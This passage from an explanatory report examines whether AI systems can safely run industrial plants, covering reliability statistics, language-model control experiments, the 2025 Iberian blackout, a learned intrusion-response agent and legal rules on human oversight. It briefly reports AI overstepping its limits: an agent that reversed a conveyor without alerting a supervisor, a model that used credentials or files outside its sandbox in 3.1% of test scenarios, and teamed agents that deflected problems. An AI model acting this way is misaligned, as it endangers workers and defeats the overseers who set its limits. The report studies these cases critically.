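That figure would apply to the average plant. If one of the hundred had an unusual reactor, its own record would cover only 8,760 hours. Many short runs can also miss faults that take time to develop. Three thousand reactors running for 100 hours each, all with clean cooling jackets, would supply 300,000 hours of evidence without showing whether the AI can control a reactor with a clogged one. Testing on a fleet also exposes every plant to any fault the test is meant to find.

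Simulation is faster and safer. An AI that makes a decision every five minutes makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If a computer could simulate each decision and its effects in a tenth of a second, the whole test would take 100 hours. A language model that needed four seconds per decision would take about 5.5 months, or less than two days with 100 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that such accelerated tests could work for very slow systems, but aircraft controls, which make ten or more decisions a second, gain little from them.

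Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests practical, and that the main doubt was now about the test itself. The simulator may leave something out, or the program that marks the answers may be wrong. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the simulator omits a condition that would make the AI fail once a month, the owner should expect more than one failure a year on average, however many simulated hours the AI completes. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that even expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents will be very rare often turn out to be wrong.

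A vendor's past projects add only limited evidence of reliability. If five earlier installations succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth a 6/7 chance of success, or about 86%. This assumes that the sixth plant resembles the other five, which may be optimistic, since the trials with Trane needed a lot of engineering at each site.

An owner also cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two AIs that check each other. If each missed one fault in 1,000 independently, both would miss one in a million. But experiments with separately written programs found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of one such experiment in which a majority vote among three versions improved reliability by a factor of five to nine, which is useful but far from a thousandfold. Language models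 trained on much of the same text may also share mistakes.

Mathematical proof could replace some testing, but it is more practical for the fixed logic around the AI than for the AI itself. Even then, Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real system.

### Why old evidence expires

Daniels and Tudor argue that a failure-free record applies only to the same software version, running on the same hardware with the same pattern of use. After any change, the record should start again from zero unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter.

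If a vendor updates a model every three months, each version runs for about 2,190 hours on one plant. Even if a version never fails in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate can't fall below one failure in 730 hours, or about one a month. Running the same version on 100 plants without a failure would lower the bound to one in 73,000 hours, which is still short of the target.

An engineer can sometimes show that an update to ordinary software did not change the important part of the program, but this is much harder with a retrained model. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* warns that training shifts a model's behaviour across all its inputs. After extra training, one of the models tested, Mistral's 8x7B, rose from 34% to 61% correct on routine commands but fell from 19% to 9% on unexpected situations.

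Vyas and colleagues suggest that the plant keep the model version fixed and log it with every decision, since a cloud provider may change a model without notice. They also suggest that engineers replay recorded faults at each update and accept the new version only if its actions pass the same checks. This would catch many bad updates, but a version that passes on 100 recorded faults could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to 3%, and it may fail on faults that nobody recorded.

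Keeping the old version does not prevent model drift, the loss of accuracy as the plant changes. Deposits build up, technicians replace valves, and suppliers send slightly different raw materials. The recorded faults also become out of date because they came from the plant before these changes.

Owners can learn more from their evidence by counting hours separately for each operating condition. If a plant is in trouble 2% of the time, a year's record contains about 175 hours of trouble. A year without failures would then bound the AI's failure rate in those conditions at only one in 58 hours. These counts also show when an AI is entering conditions in which it has little experience, so the owner can narrow its permitted range until it has more.

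### Experiments with language models in control

Experiments with language-model agents have been too small to establish low failure rates, but they show some of the ways agents fail.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) built a system in which a language model proposes an action, a simulation tests it and a validator checks the result. If the action fails, another agent explains the problem and the model tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the design calls for a cautious fallback controller or a person to take over.

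The first experiment tested planning on randomly generated maps of operating modes, with 20 maps at each of ten sizes. The model had to find a permitted route from a faulty mode to normal operation. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid route on the first attempt in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on map size, and always found one within five retries. It took three to four seconds on average. A small version of Meta's Llama succeeded in only 30% of cases on the largest maps and took up to 37 seconds on average. It often proposed routes that the system had already rejected, despite instructions to avoid them.

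Even with a perfect score on 200 maps, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The maps did not come from real plants, and a conventional search program would solve such a puzzle every time. The test shows that retries can correct a model's mistakes, but it gives little reason to use a language model for this task.

Their other test used two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. The model had to hold the average temperature steady by adjusting the power. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard conventional kind. In simulation, the errors were 0.62 degrees for GPT-3.5, 0.21 for the PID controller, and 0.82 for the newer GPT-4o.

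Decisions on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. The temperature kept changing during that time, so the model worked from old readings, which led to more retries. The model also made physics mistakes. It once split the power equally between the heaters although one was already hotter, and another time its forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. When the retries ran out, the software applied the best command it had found, so the experiment did not test the handover to a fallback or a person.

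In the 2026 tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, the language model plans a recovery but cannot execute it. Each proposal must pass a separate check, and an engineered fallback takes over if proposals keep failing. This is a form of bounded autonomy because actions that pass the check do not need a person's approval. The tutorial supplies two simulated plants for testing, a set of mixing tanks and a stirred reactor, but reports no success rates. Vyas and colleagues advise against using a language model where written rules already cover the faults or where the plant must react within milliseconds.

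The difference between routine work and surprises is clearest in the digital-twin research, which tested agents on 100 situations from a laboratory production line. The table shows the share of correct commands from three of the five models:

| Model | Routine, before extra training | Unexpected, before | Routine, after | Unexpected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 100% | 100% |
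| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 50% | 94% | 97% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 34% | 19% | 61% | 9% |

In one unexpected situation, a conveyor failed to move forward. The agent should have alerted a supervisor, but it ran the conveyor backwards for two seconds to clear a possible jam. Its explanation sounded reasonable, but the same action on a different machine could have injured someone.

GPT-4o's perfect score after training is encouraging, but it covers only about 32 unexpected situations, so the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The training examples came from the same production system, so the score is weak evidence about surprises the training did not cover. A plant owner who saw only the scores on routine situations would have missed the untrained model's main weakness.

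The November 2026 *OperAItor* experiment used a more realistic plant. In one set of runs, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model could make a new decision every five minutes. Without a checker, the plant stopped in nine of the 20 scenarios. It stopped in 11 when a second call to the same model checked the decisions, and in five when a simulation checked them. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so the difference between nine and five could be chance. The simulation was also an exact copy of the plant, an advantage no real plant owner would have.

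The simulated plant was paused while the models generated their responses. In one scenario, the plant would stop about seven minutes after the fault without intervention, so including the delay could have changed the result. GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 14 for a simple conventional program and 18 for the larger GPT-5 mini.

Scores from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and small models are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Results are also hard to compare across plants and vendors. *ADMITBench* (2026) offers a common format for evaluating the industrial actions that language models propose, but it has been demonstrated in only two settings so far.

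A more capable agent will not necessarily stay within its authority. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of test scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Srinivasan and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) that agents working in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems than agents working alone.

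### Comparing AI with human operators

Supporters of autonomy reply that human operators have never met such a standard either. Plants do not require 300,000 failure-free hours before letting someone work in the control room, and an operator who works 1,800 hours a year for 30 years accumulates only 54,000. Even a career without a dangerous mistake would bound that operator's error rate at only one in 18,000 hours.

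Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 1993 about robotic surgery. When people often fail at a task, they wrote, a moderately dependable machine can reduce the risk. Insisting on near-perfect machines could then lead to more deaths.

Safety engineers already have to assume that an operator responding to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, because HSE limits the risk reduction they can claim for alarm responses to a factor of 10. An AI could show that it meets this modest standard by responding correctly to about 30 representative faults in a row, which is a realistic test and much easier than 300,000 hours of running. But the factor of 10 only limits what engineers may claim and does not measure how often trained operators actually fail.

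Critics answer that people and AI systems fail differently. A hundred plants have hundreds of operators, who are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day. If all the plants run the same AI, a fault like the leap-day error could affect every one of them at once, even if the AI's average record is better. Engineers also designed the plants' alarms, trips and procedures around decades of experience with human error, and these protections may be less suited to the mistakes an AI makes.

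For a simulator comparison of AI and trained operators to be fair, the clock would have to keep running, both would need the same safety systems beneath them, and the operators should have their usual procedures and colleagues. Researchers would need to measure:

- how often each failed to prevent harm, and how serious the harm was
- how often each made a healthy plant worse during normal running
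- how often each shut the plant down unnecessarily
- how performance changed on faults that neither had practised
- whether different operators, or different copies of the AI, failed on the same faults

Counting only emergencies would favour an AI that handles faults well but causes some of its own, while looking only at average errors would hide rare disasters.

Such a study would be affordable if errors were fairly common. If operators mishandled 10% of faults and the AI 5%, researchers would need to test each on about 430 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per fault, the operators would spend about 215 hours on the simulator. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, each would need about 4,700 faults, and the operators would spend more than 2,300 hours. A large company or a group of plants could pay for that, and the result would be more useful than another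 month without failures on a plant where faults are rare.

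## When events move faster than people can act

Comparing AI with human operators means little if the operators have no time to respond. On 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed 27 seconds after the first large group of power plants disconnected. Events like this are a good reason to let machines act without human approval. Whether the machines need to be AI depends on whether engineers could have written down the right response beforehand.

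### From milliseconds to days

A power grid needs responses at very different speeds:

| Response | Typical time | What or who acts |
|---|---|---|
| A protection relay disconnects a plant because the voltage is too high | 0.05 to 1 second | Fixed logic |
| Power plants adjust their output to steady the grid's frequency | Starts within 2 seconds, complete within 30 | Automatic controls |
| Software checks what would happen if a line or a plant failed | Every 5 to 10 minutes | Software that advises operators |
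| Operators diagnose an unfamiliar fault | Minutes to hours | People |
| Planners choose which plants will run | Hours to a day ahead | People with optimisation software |

The relay times are two settings from simulations in *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025). The frequency figures are European requirements described in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). The interval for the checking software comes from *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry.

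People can't take part in the two fastest responses, but they choose the settings in advance. The fastest setting isn't always the best. In one of the grids that Albustami and Taha simulated, lengthening the relays' delay from 0.05 to 0.2 seconds reduced the number of disconnected plants from 17 to 6, though it made little difference in the other grids.

### The nuclear 30-minute rule

Nuclear engineers design plants so that safety doesn't depend on operators at the start of an accident. *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the British version of this rule: for all fast-acting faults ("typically less than 30 minutes"), safety systems should start automatically, and no human intervention should then be necessary.

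By this standard, the total loss of cooling in the example reactor is a fast fault, because the temperature reaches the trip limit in about 12 minutes. The cooling failure at T2 Laboratories was also a fast fault, because it left the operators about ten minutes to respond.

The rule limits what designers may assume about operators, but it doesn't stop operators from interfering, as they did at Three Mile Island. Half an hour also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, since the operators there needed more than two hours. The rule doesn't require AI either, since conventional equipment started the plant's emergency pumps automatically in 1979.

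### How the Iberian grid collapsed

The blackout began with a voltage problem. Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines can produce more than they absorb. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so nearby equipment has to absorb the surplus.

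ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The sequence of events below follows the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and the fuller account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power flows oscillate in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage |
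| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants in Spain reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar power disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
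| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that when these plants reduced their output by 500 MW, they also absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 MVAr when they disconnected. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage for the remaining plants and caused more of them to disconnect.

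According to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026), Spain had not adapted its controls to a grid with so much renewable power, but renewable power itself did not cause the blackout. Wind and solar plants can regulate voltage, and already did in Portugal, but Spain did not use them for this.

### What machines and operators did

Some automatic equipment made the collapse worse. The relays that disconnected the plants were meant to protect equipment from high voltage, but the panel found that many had settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Some acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass.

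Load shedding then worked as designed. It disconnects customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means there is too little generation. But those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them tended to raise the voltage further, as Bialek explains. The voltage was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds, according to the panel's final report, and European incident rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

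Operators could do almost nothing by then. Spain had coils called shunt reactors that absorb reactive power, but people had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the coils minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage, and had no time to reconnect them. The tap changers that adjust voltage at transformers worked automatically, but according to Bialek they had deliberate delays to avoid unnecessary wear. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

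The operators had more options earlier in the day. Voltages had begun to vary significantly by 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and warns that rapid switching can change the grid faster than software that reports every five or ten minutes can show. Operators may then be making decisions from outdated data. According to pv magazine, the operators that day also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators supplied.

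EPRI asks why the operators didn't start hydroelectric plants, which can begin regulating voltage quickly. In recorded calls, the operators discussed a shortage of suitable plants in the south and said the order in which the market selects plants was an obstacle. The recordings don't show whether they thought they had the authority to override it. Two power companies with plants in Spain, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, so they had an interest in how it described the grid operator's choices. The question about authority is still fair, because people had hours to make the grid safer, even if the last 90 seconds were beyond human control.

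Better software might have helped them use those hours. Albustami and Taha built a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduces the mechanism of the blackout. They then used a method based on the grid's equations, with no machine learning, to find which events could start a cascade. Before the voltage rose, the method checked 74 possible events in 220 seconds. It flagged all 33 events that full simulations confirmed as dangerous, and 11 that were safe. It also flagged the drop in renewable output that started the simulated collapse.

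The check takes nearly four minutes, which would be too slow during an 84-second collapse, but operators could run it repeatedly through a morning. It also needs data that many grid operators lack. In tests on smaller simulated grids, the method had too little information to judge 98% of the plants when it was given only measurements from the transmission side. An AI adviser with the same measurements would lack the same information.

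### Does speed call for AI?

The panel recommends mostly conventional remedies for the fast part of the collapse: automatic switching for the coils, better relay settings, and plants that respond to voltage. France already switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse.

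A plant can respond to voltage by following a simple rule, such as absorbing an extra 5 MVAr for every kilovolt above 400 kV. At 410 kV, it would absorb an extra 50 MVAr. An engineer can read this rule, calculate its effect and test it. Albustami and Taha simulated a rule of this kind on three test grids, using the event with the largest predicted cascade on each. The number of plants that disconnected fell from 11 to 2 on the first grid, from 4 to 0 on the second and from 17 to 1 on the third. In these simulations, a fixed rule therefore provided most of the benefit of acting quickly without any machine learning.

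Supporters of learned control can point to the load shedding, which was fast, fixed and correctly built but failed because its designers had planned for a different emergency. A controller that accounted for the whole situation might have kept the customers connected and used other equipment to lower the voltage.

But this was the first blackout of its kind in Europe, so an AI trained on past emergencies would have had no example to learn from. Engineers could have added rising voltage to a training simulator only if they had anticipated it, in which case they could also have written a rule for it. A learned controller might have generalised from other cases, but its owner would have needed evidence that it would do so before the emergency happened.

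Some events are also too fast for any controller. In one simulated case, disconnecting a large load pushed the voltage past a plant's limit within 5 milliseconds, while the fastest available device needed 20 milliseconds to start responding. The only remedy is to run the grid with a larger margin beforehand.

Speed and variety together determine what kind of control a task needs:

| | Engineers can list the situations | The situations are too varied to list |
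|---|---|---|
| People have time to act | Written procedures and ordinary control | People, perhaps with advisory AI |
| People have no time to act | Trips, relays and other fixed logic | The strongest case for learned control |

Many industrial emergencies belong in the bottom left. For example, when a cooling pump fails, fixed logic starts the spare. To justify using AI in the bottom right, a supporter has to show that the situations are too varied to list, that some action would help, and that the AI chooses it reliably. Today's language models may also be too slow for the fastest of these tasks, though small neural networks are much faster. In the 2025 experiment by Vyas and Mercangöz, GPT-4o needed three to four seconds to plan a recovery. At that speed, a model could make only seven to nine decisions between the Granada trip and the collapse.

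### Defending a plant against intruders

Cyber defence is the hardest case for those who prefer fixed logic, because attackers can study the rules and change their methods to avoid them. They may also move quickly. In October 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen reported that AI agents in an isolated test lab had broken through to industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). An attack that fast could finish before an on-call engineer who needs half an hour to log in can respond.

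Some attacks are slower. Lee describes a group that spent months mapping control loops, which gave defenders plenty of time to notice it. The argument for automatic defence applies to the last stage, when an intruder is about to interfere with the process.

Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent for this job at KTH in Stockholm. They emulated a small plant in software, with two water tanks, two PLCs, two computers that run the operators' screens and an engineer's workstation. The attacker starts in the office network, looks for computers, breaks into one, learns how it controls the tanks and then tampers with them.

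Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six numbers. One counts the packets of data passing between the parts of the network, three count the traffic between the office and each of the three computers, and two count the traffic to and from the PLCs. Normal work produces packets too, so the agent has to infer what the attacker is doing. It then chooses one of seven actions:

- do nothing
- reset one of the three computers
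- reset one of the two tank processes
- reset everything

A reset restarts the equipment and changes its passwords and network address, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt the plant.

The agent learned from a table of penalties. It lost 10 points in every 30-second period for each tank under the attacker's control. It also lost 2 points for resetting a computer, 3 for resetting a tank process, and 12 for resetting everything. If the agent considered only the next period, resetting a tank process would be worthwhile whenever the chance of tampering was above 30%, because 30% of 10 points is 3.

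Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 periods of traffic, or about 14 days, to learn what attacks look like. Measuring how traffic varies with every combination of plant state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly 100 years, so they assumed that traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing. They then trained the agent in simulation in about an hour on a laptop processor.

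The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them with each new set of counts. In the emulated plant, its costs were close to those of an agent that could see everything, including the attacker's actions. In simulation, it also beat a fixed rule that used the same kind of guesses and reset whatever had the highest expected cost once that cost passed a threshold. This is some evidence that learning can improve on fixed logic when the situation is hard to observe.

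However, the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler trained and tested the agent against the same three strategies: one that heads straight for the tanks, one that explores first, and one that avoids equipment the defender has recently reset. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that the best agent therefore works from a description of its adversary. The reason for using a learned defender was that nobody can list every attack in advance, but this experiment tested only attacks that the researchers had listed.

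Every test also included an attacker, whereas a real plant's network is free of intruders most of the time. An agent that decides every 30 seconds makes about 1.05 million decisions a year. If it wrongly reset something once in 10,000 decisions, the plant would have about 105 needless resets a year, or two a week. An attacker who knew about the agent might also provoke resets by sending suspicious traffic.

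Le and Stadler leave operational safety and tests on industrial equipment to future work. In their table, resetting a tank process carries a 3-point penalty whatever the process is doing. In the example reactor, the harm would depend heavily on the timing. If restarting the PLC shut off the cooling for 30 seconds, the liquid would warm by about 0.4 °C. If the restart took ten minutes, the liquid would reach about 91 °C, past the alarm and less than two minutes from the trip. An agent that sees only packet counts can't tell whether the reactor is full and hot or empty for cleaning.

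The agent's estimates could be useful even if it couldn't reset equipment. As Pogorelec suggests, a screen could show the probability that an intruder controls each computer, and this wouldn't require reinforcement learning. The screen would help only if someone were there to respond in time.

### Authority approved in advance

A compromise is for the owner to approve certain actions before an emergency, when people have time to think. The owner specifies what counts as an emergency, what evidence must be present, which actions the machine may take and when its authority ends. Safety trips already work this way. The owner could also authorise an AI to act when it recognises an attack, with fixed logic checking that the plant is in a suitable state before any action.

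For the example reactor, an owner might write these rules:

| Defensive action | Approved in advance? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link between the office and plant networks | Yes | The PLCs and operators can run the reactor without it |
| Reset one operator's screen | Yes | Another screen is working and no process alarm is active |
| Reset the PLC that controls cooling | Only when the reactor is empty | A level sensor that the AI cannot alter confirms it |
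| Reset everything at once | No | The operators would lose sight of the process, so a person decides |
| Change or reset the safety trip | Never | The AI has no access to it |

Cutting the office link is the easiest action to approve. It passes the reversibility test because staff can reconnect the link before the interruption does lasting harm. An automatic cut within a minute would also give the engineer on call time to investigate. If false alarms cut the link twice a month and each interruption cost $1,000, the owner would pay $24,000 a year for this protection. When there are a few minutes to spare, the AI could announce the action and let an operator veto it.

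A response approved for one emergency can worsen another developing at the same time. In the Iberian blackout, French and Spanish grid operators calmed oscillations with actions they had agreed in advance, but those actions also made the high voltage worse (UK Energy Research Centre, *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026). Each approval therefore needs conditions that block the action, such as a voltage above which nobody may reconnect a line without first adding equipment to absorb reactive power. The owner should also review the approvals whenever the plant changes, since an action that was safe with two cooling pumps may be dangerous while one is under repair.

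Advance approval can help people as well as machines. If Spain's grid operators were unsure whether they could start expensive plants outside the market's order, a written rule allowing this above a certain voltage would have removed the doubt. They could have applied it without AI while there was still time.

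## Who is accountable in law

When an owner approves an AI's actions in advance, the decision moves to people who have time to think, but this can make it harder to say who is accountable for a mistake. Suppose an AI recommends raising the reactor's feed by a tenth while deposits are clogging the cooling jacket. The operator approves after 20 seconds, the reactor overheats, and hot liquid burns a technician. The operator made the final decision, but other people had already decided how many recommendations the operator must handle, how much feed the PLC will accept, and how thoroughly to test the model.

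### Deciding, preventing and paying

Calling someone accountable can mean that they had the job of making the decision, that they had enough information, time and authority to prevent the harm, or that they are liable for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, and a company can be liable even if its directors never heard of the decision.

| | What they decided | How they could have prevented the burn |
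|---|---|---|
| Operator | To approve the higher feed | By refusing, if there was time and a separate way to check the jacket |
| Plant manager | How many recommendations each operator handles | By adding staff or allowing fewer recommendations |
| Engineer | The highest feed rate the PLC accepts | By lowering that limit as the jacket clogged |
| Vendor | How to train and test the model | By testing it with clogged jackets |

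The AI is not in the table because it cannot pay damages or lose a licence. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners holds humans responsible for functional safety, so the remaining question is which humans are responsible.

### When approval is only a signature

An operator can fairly answer for an approval if they had:

- enough time to check the recommendation
- evidence that did not come from the AI
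- the training to judge it
- the authority to refuse, and a plant that stays safe if they do

A manager can often work out beforehand whether the operator will have enough time to check an AI's recommendations. An AI that recommends ten setpoint changes every five minutes gives the operator 120 to approve or refuse each hour. If a proper check takes three minutes, the operator can check 20 of them and has to decide on the other 100 without checking them. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an eight-hour shift will contain about one wrong recommendation, with a five in six chance that the operator doesn't check it. Blaming the operator for missing it would hide the manager's decision about workload, and the next operator would be just as likely to miss one.

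Operators should still bear some responsibility. An operator who has ten minutes and a working flow meter, and approves a request without looking at the meter, has done the job badly. But a missed error does not prove carelessness, since even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. Investigators could better judge whether an operator was careless if the plant's logs recorded how long the operator had, what the screen showed and how many other requests were waiting.

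Human approval therefore doesn't always give the clearest accountability. Under bounded autonomy, an engineer may have weeks to choose the AI's limits and can explain the choice afterwards. Under autonomous operation, the owner and vendor have no operator to blame, but if the AI fails in a way nobody tested, it may be hard to show what either should have foreseen.

### Human approval in California

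California's SB 833 came closest to legally requiring a human in the loop. State senator Jerry McNerney's first version declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing a plan on critical infrastructure. Taken literally, that would also have ruled out some advisory AI, because a recommended repair schedule is a plan.

Later versions of California's SB 833 allowed AI to propose plans. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 833* (2025), a person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve each plan or action before execution. Each agency would also have had to name at least one employee to oversee the AI. Every year, that employee would have taken training and assessed the system, including any risk of mass casualties or of property damage above $500,000.

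The bill applied only to state agencies that used AI to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. A state agency that used AI to run dams and pumps would have had to comply, but a private refinery would not.

The bill's main exception would have allowed bounded autonomy by letting the agency review an AI's actions periodically where prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation. But this test didn't consider whether the AI's actions were safe or reversible, so an AI that makes dangerous decisions quickly would have met it more easily than one that makes harmless decisions slowly. The bill also did not require conventional limits on an AI that used the exception, or say how often reviews had to happen. With weekly reviews, an AI that acts every five minutes would take 2,016 actions between reviews, although someone would still have had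 to watch it live.

The agency's own oversight staff would have decided whether the exception applied. An earlier version had a narrower exception, for existing systems that would become unstable if they had to pause for human oversight.

McNerney also dropped a proposal for mandatory incident reports, which had drawn most of the industry's opposition. It would have required a report of any AI failure that needed manual intervention to prevent harm or restore service, within four hours for urgent threats. These reports could have provided a public count of how often AI controllers fail, which vendors' trials rarely provide.

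The Senate passed the bill in June 2025, by 37 votes to 0 according to the Assembly committee, or 36 to 0 according to *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The bill did not get past the Assembly's committees. CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 833* (2025), lists it as "held in committee and under submission" on 13 August 2026, after the bill's 1 July 2026 deadline for agencies to comply. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

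### A written policy in Montana

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025, is much lighter and mainly protects people's right to own and use computers. The original bill would also have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this duty, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

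The duty would have been useful but hard to apply. For the reactor with failed cooling, a reasonable time would be a few minutes. "Human control" may also be the wrong fallback, since few companies are sure they could run a plant by hand for more than two days. A better rule would have let conventional automation take over.

The remaining duty is to write a risk-management policy. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the policy to be reasonable and to take account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI risk framework. The owner must write it "after deploying the system", but the section sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

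Unlike the California bill, the act covers private companies. It applies to 22 categories of facility, including power plants, water systems and major factories, if an AI at least partly controls the facility and makes or substantially shapes consequential decisions. An AI that only advises may fall outside the rule because it doesn't control the facility.

The act permits all three positions, including autonomous operation with no way to switch the AI off. It could also make stricter rules harder to pass later, because the state must show that any restriction on computing is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing explosions would probably qualify, but the state would have to prove that a rule such as mandatory human approval was no broader than necessary.

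### Safety components in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates industrial AI mainly by its purpose and the consequences of failure, not by how much authority the AI has. The Act's strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

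A vendor can't avoid this classification just by adding an approval button. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within the listed uses. At most, it can help a vendor show that the AI only does narrow or preparatory tasks. The draft also treats agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so splitting an AI into an "adviser" and an "executor" would not avoid the classification either.

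The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the preamble, systems meant solely for purposes like optimisation, automation or convenience have no safety function. But *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that such a system can still be a safety component because of what would happen if it failed.

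For example, an AI might save electricity by slowing a city's water pumps. Its purpose is to optimise, but its failure would endanger people if a bad command could empty the tanks and let contaminated water into the pipes. If independent controls kept the tanks from falling too low, the vendor could argue more strongly that the AI was not a safety component. The law therefore gives vendors a reason to limit an AI with conventional controls.

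The Commission's draft examples show how fine the distinctions are. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, includes these:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | AI that forecasts electricity demand |
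| AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | AI that detects grid anomalies for an operator to check |

The two descriptions of grid anomaly detection could fit the same program. The second also relies on the operator's involvement, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule that human involvement does not affect classification.

Another example is AI that warns a grid control centre of coming outages. The Commission does not consider it high-risk because it is one precaution among several, and because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning overlooks missed warnings. FirstEnergy's operators lost control of the grid in 2003 partly because their alarms had stopped working. If a company relied on the AI and dropped its other precautions, the AI's failure could endanger people, and its classification should change.

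The rules also leave many plants out. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, notes that they apply only if a government has designated the company as a "critical entity". The same AI could be high-risk at a large waterworks and unregulated at a small one. Chemical plants are not on the list, so an AI that controlled the example reactor would not be high-risk under this part of the Act. It might still be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU safety law covers, if that law requires an outside assessment.

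### What human oversight means in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy.

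The article doesn't require a person to approve every industrial action, so it permits bounded autonomy. It could also permit autonomous operation if people could still understand and stop the AI. A nominal supervisor would not be enough. The operator in the earlier example, who receives 120 approval requests an hour, can formally refuse each one, but an inspector could reasonably ask whether that oversight is effective.

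Human oversight is only one of the duties. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, also lists risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, accuracy and an assessment of compliance. None of these duties applied to industrial AI by December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The date depends on why the system is high-risk:

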